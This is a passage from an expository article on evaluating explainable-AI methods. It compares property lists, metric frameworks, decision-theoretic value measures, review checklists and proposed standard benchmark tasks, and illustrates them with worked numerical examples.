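| | Covariate complexity | People can understand its features and how they interact |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format is clear |
| | Confidence | It states how certain the model or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe |
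| | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

The list gives researchers a common vocabulary and matches each automated test to the properties it can measure. It does not weight the properties or set passing scores. Nauta and colleagues want minimum standards but do not set any. They accept that a method may not do well on all twelve properties, since a complete explanation is rarely short, and they allow any trade-off that the method's authors justify. They suggest publishing the results as a chart or a set of consumer labels, with a separate score for each property.

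Many of those labels would be blank today. Of the 361 papers reviewed, only two measured whether an explanation's stated confidence was accurate, and only two measured controllability.

Dembinsky and colleagues cover only tests without participants. Their framework, VXAI, sorts the metrics from 362 papers into 41 groups and links each group to one or more of seven properties: parsimony (compactness), plausibility, coverage, fidelity (correctness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. It also records which kinds of explanation a metric suits and how far the researcher has to interfere with the model or data:

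1. Some metrics need only the explanation and the input, such as a count of highlighted words.
2. Others also use the model's outputs or internal activity.
3. Deletion and similar metrics change the input.
4. Randomisation and retraining change the model.
5. The most demanding metrics need specially prepared data or models, such as pictures with planted features.

These levels help people rule out tests they cannot run. A bank with a finished model can usually delete features from its inputs, but may not be able to retrain the model or replace its data.

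The two lists differ on what counts as quality. VXAI includes efficiency, while Nauta and colleagues exclude running time because it doesn't directly affect the explanation. A method that takes an hour to explain one prediction could do perfectly on Nauta and colleagues' list and badly on VXAI's. That delay would matter a lot to a radiologist with patients waiting, but very little to an auditor who examines a model once a year.

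Dembinsky and colleagues would put fidelity first when in doubt, and they consider parsimony the most practical concern for making explanations accessible. But few of the metrics have a clear threshold for a good score, and the review did not test how the metrics behave in practice. Nineteen of the 41 groups of metrics suit only one kind of explanation, and only two groups have documented uses for explanations in ordinary language. Adopting VXAI would therefore not make heatmaps and written explanations comparable on most metrics.

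*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) examined fifteen literature surveys and found eleven measurable criteria, but no minimum acceptable score for any of them. Without one, researchers can tell whether one method beats another, but not whether either is good enough to use. The paper proposes comparing methods by appropriate trust, which means users accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. That would suit a radiologist who receives advice, but not a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

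### From a list to a ranking

When two methods are compared on several scores, one ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on every score. Otherwise someone has to decide how much each score matters. For example, if method A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for compactness, and method B scores 0.7 and 0.8, their ranking depends on how much weight each score is given.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on compactness | Method A | Method B |
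|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | **0.75** |
| 75% | 25% | **0.775** | 0.725 |

An auditor might prefer the second set of weights, and a company that writes to its customers might prefer the first. Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for combining metrics into one score, including weighted sums, but no agreement on how to do it. A standard that fixed the weights would implicitly favour some uses over others.

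A fixed list also gives developers a reason to optimise for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this already happens with counterfactuals. Many programs that generate them search for the smallest change to the input that reverses the model's decision. If a researcher then grades the result by the size of the change, a good grade mostly confirms that the search worked.

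Supporters of a list can reply that several scores are harder to manipulate than one. For instance, removing most of an explanation's features improves its score for compactness, but a good test of completeness would usually detect the loss. A weighted total could hide the poor completeness score, which is a reason to report the scores separately.

### Starting from a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts with the decision that an explanation is supposed to improve. The researcher has to specify what might be true, how likely each possibility is, which actions are available, and how each action scores under each possibility. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering it scores 0.5 either way.

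They then imagine an ideal user, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the facts and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The value of a piece of information is

value = ideal user's expected score with the information − ideal user's expected score without it.

By this measure, an explanation is worthless to an ideal user who already has the model's full input. The explanation method computes a heatmap from the X-ray and the model's output, so the heatmap can't contain any information about the patient that isn't in the X-ray. Guo and colleagues conclude that such explanations can help people only because people don't extract all the information from the input themselves.

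They therefore calculate three values:

- The *theoretic value* is how much an ideal user gains from the full input, compared with knowing only how common each fact is. It is the same for every explanation method. If it is low, the task is a poor place to test explanations, because even perfect use of the input would hardly help. For the biopsy decision, it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the input.

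- The *human-complementary value* is how much useful information people's own decisions leave out. Researchers can calculate it for the full input or for the explanation alone.

- The *behavioural value* is how much real people improve when they receive the explanation, preferably in a randomised experiment.

### Ten points available, three points gained

Suppose an AI gives advice on yes-or-no decisions and is right 80% of the time. People who see only the advice follow it, so they are also right 80% of the time. Now add an explanation that exposes half of the AI's errors, or 10 in every 100 decisions, and never casts doubt on correct advice. An ideal user would reverse those 10 decisions and be right 90% of the time, while real users in this example are right 83% of the time.

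information in the explanation = 90 − 80 = 10 points

people's gain from it = 83 − 80 = 3 points

share of the available gain = 3 / 10 = 30%.

The explanation's human-complementary value is 10 points, and its behavioural value is 3 points. The ideal user in this example sees people's decisions and the explanation but not the full input, so the explanation can still give that user new information.

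Now suppose a second explanation exposes only 4 of the 20 errors, and people who see it also reach 83%.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors exposed, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Ideal user's accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Real users' accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Share of the available gain | 3 of 10 points | 3 of 4 points |

An experiment that measured only people's accuracy would find no difference between the explanations. But a clearer display or some training might add up to seven points with the first explanation and at most one with the second. To improve accuracy further with the second, its developers would need to put more information into it. Researchers could not tell from the totals why people fell short with the first explanation. People may have overlooked seven of the errors it exposed, or noticed all ten but also reversed seven pieces of correct advice. Researchers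 would have to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

### When the ranking depends on the use

The value of an explanation also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an AI has labelled 100 scans clear, but 20 of them show a tumour. Explanation C gives reason to doubt the label on 10 of the tumour scans and 12 of the healthy ones. Explanation D gives reason to doubt it on 4 tumour scans and no healthy ones.

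If every mistake counts equally, acting on C's warnings would correct 10 mistakes and create 12, so an ideal user would ignore them and C would have no value. D would correct 4 mistakes. But if a missed tumour is three times as bad as a needless test, acting on C's warnings reduces harm by 10 × 3 − 12 = 18 units, and acting on D's reduces it by 4 × 3 = 12. The table also includes explanation E, which casts doubt on 10 tumour scans and no healthy ones.

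| Explanation | Value if all mistakes cost the same | Value if a missed tumour costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 18 |
| D | 4 | 12 |
| E | 10 | 30 |

C and D swap ranks when the seriousness of each kind of mistake changes, although the model and the explanations stay the same. No list of properties could rank them correctly for both hospitals. But E is best in both columns, so the claim that no ranking exists until someone states the use is slightly too strong. One explanation can be more informative however serious each mistake is. Guo and colleagues suggest looking for such cases by repeating the calculation with many different scoring rules. This works only when the users want to know the same fact. An explanation that is best for finding tumours may be useless for finding out whether a model relies on race.

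### Information and use in real experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and all three displays improved their accuracy.

| Display | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

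They attribute the gains to people's poor performance without explanations, which left a lot of room for improvement. LIME heatmaps and similar reviews each contained about a quarter to two fifths of the useful information missing from people's own decisions.

People who saw random heatmaps gained 7 points, even though random highlighting gives no information about whether a review is genuine. Perhaps any display made people more willing to follow the AI or made them read more carefully. LIME's advantage over random highlighting was only about 3 points, and the intervals overlap. Researchers therefore can't treat the whole behavioural value as evidence that people used the explanation's content, and they still need a placebo such as random highlighting.

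In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, so their claim is weaker evidence than a prediction made before a new experiment.

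They also ran an audit in which a language model, Qwen3-14B, had to tell whether another model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed the other model's most important sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all of the information needed, but seeing three raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points, and seeing five raised it by 4. Human auditors may use more or less of the information than Qwen3-14B did.

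### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want evaluation to begin with a purpose, but they ask for less mathematics. They propose five checks for papers about explanations.

| Check | What a paper should provide | Common failing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise goal that reflects the users and their purpose | A circular or undefined goal |
| Falsifiable claims | An experiment that could prove the main claim wrong | Claims without evidence |
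| Faithfulness | A test of correctness that suits the goal | A picture presented as proof |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | A vague claim, such as "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | A test with people in the intended setting, or a metric validated for that task | Only artificial metrics |

Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners shows why they object to one test for every use. Twenty respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 18 wanted to debug a model, and 3 mentioned complying with regulations. Twenty wanted to increase trust, but under the checklist this kind of goal is too vague unless a paper defines it further.

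The checklist helps reviewers decide whether a paper supports its claims, but it does not rank explanation methods. Two papers that use different tasks and scores could both pass all five checks, and readers still couldn't compare their results. The checklist also sets no minimum quality for experiments, so a paper with a very small user study might pass the last check.

Even supporters of task-based evaluation disagree about whether explanations need to be correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider correctness necessary in most cases, with exceptions such as when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output. Guo and colleagues describe it as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

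Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, illustrates the disagreement. The highlights would help people decide when to accept advice, so they would have high behavioural value, but they would fail a test of correctness. They would also mislead an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on, and the auditor's wrong answers would give the explanation a low score. A task-based test can therefore measure correctness indirectly, as long as the task is to find out something about the model.

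### Objections to a separate test for each use

The main objection to testing each use separately is that the results would have no common scale. One study might report dollars saved by fraud analysts, another correct diagnoses, and a third loan applicants who later succeed. A developer whose method did well in the first study would have little idea how it would do in the others, and researchers could choose whichever task made their method look best.

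The chosen score may also leave out something important. In response to Jessica Hullman's blog post on the decision-based approach, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader gives the example of a loan officer. The AI recommends rejecting an applicant, and the explanation shows that it expects the applicant to have less job security because they are transgender. The officer grants the loan anyway. If the score counts only repayments, the explanation may have lowered it, even though the officer had a good reason for granting the loan. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision problem wrongly.

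Another reader points out that a radiologist who is responsible for the final decision may refuse to use a system without explanations. An explanation could then be worth having even if it slightly lowers accuracy compared with unexplained advice, because the realistic alternative is no AI. The decision-based method can include this benefit, but only if the researcher compares explained advice with no AI.

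The ideal user's score is also hard to calculate for images and text. Almost every X-ray is unique, so a program that looks up the right answer for each one would score perfectly on old cases but have no answers for new ones. Guo and colleagues group similar inputs and check the result on separate data, so the score they calculate for the ideal user depends on how they form the groups.

### What formal requirements settle

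In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability of AI systems. According to its official summary, the specification describes approaches for meeting the objectives of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users, and gives guidance on which approaches suit which objectives. This is closer to the task-based view than to a universal ranking. The summary mentions no measurable test or minimum score.

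A law can also require an explanation without specifying how to test it. American lenders must state their principal reasons for rejecting an application, but in the earlier credit example, different pairs of reasons scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Standard tasks for each use

Researchers could compromise by agreeing on a few standard tasks for each common use, and on what every study must report. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark but support benchmarks for specific tasks, and they propose validating automated metrics separately for each task. For example, if experiments showed that shorter explanations help engineers find faults, researchers could use length to estimate how useful an explanation is for that task, without assuming that length also matters to doctors.

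The standard tasks might look like this:

| Use | Task | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to accept advice | Judge cases in which some of the advice is wrong | Cost of mistakes, compared with advice alone |
| Auditing a model | Search for planted flaws in several models | Flaws found and false alarms |
| Advising a rejected applicant | Choose a change to the application | Share who would then qualify, and the effort required |
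| Repairing a model | Find and correct a known fault | Errors that remain after the repair |

Every method in a row would be tested on the same cases and scored by the same rule, so developers could compare methods for that use. There would be no overall winner across rows. Each use would still need several tasks, and organisers would need to replace the cases regularly so that developers could not tailor their methods to them.

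Standard reporting would make the results easier to interpret. For advice, a study could report people's accuracy with the advice alone and with the explanation, the ideal user's accuracy, and people's accuracy with a placebo. In the worked example, reporting 80, 83 and 90 is much more informative than reporting a gain of 3 points, and a placebo result of 82 would change the conclusion again. Studies could also report a correctness score with its settings, the time people took and the uncertainty of each result. Users with different priorities could then weight these results themselves.

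Calculating the ideal user's score first could also save money. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, reliably detecting a 3-point gain takes about 390 people per group. Estimating the largest gain the explanation could produce takes only cases with known answers and a sample of decisions made without the explanation. If that gain is only one point, a large experiment is unlikely to be worth its cost.

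Agreed tasks would also make it easier to set minimum scores, because the organisation that uses the explanations knows the consequences of mistakes and delays. A retailer could require an explanation to prevent enough fraud to cover the cost of the extra seconds analysts spend reading it. A hospital could set a different minimum for the same method, because mistakes and delays have different consequences there.
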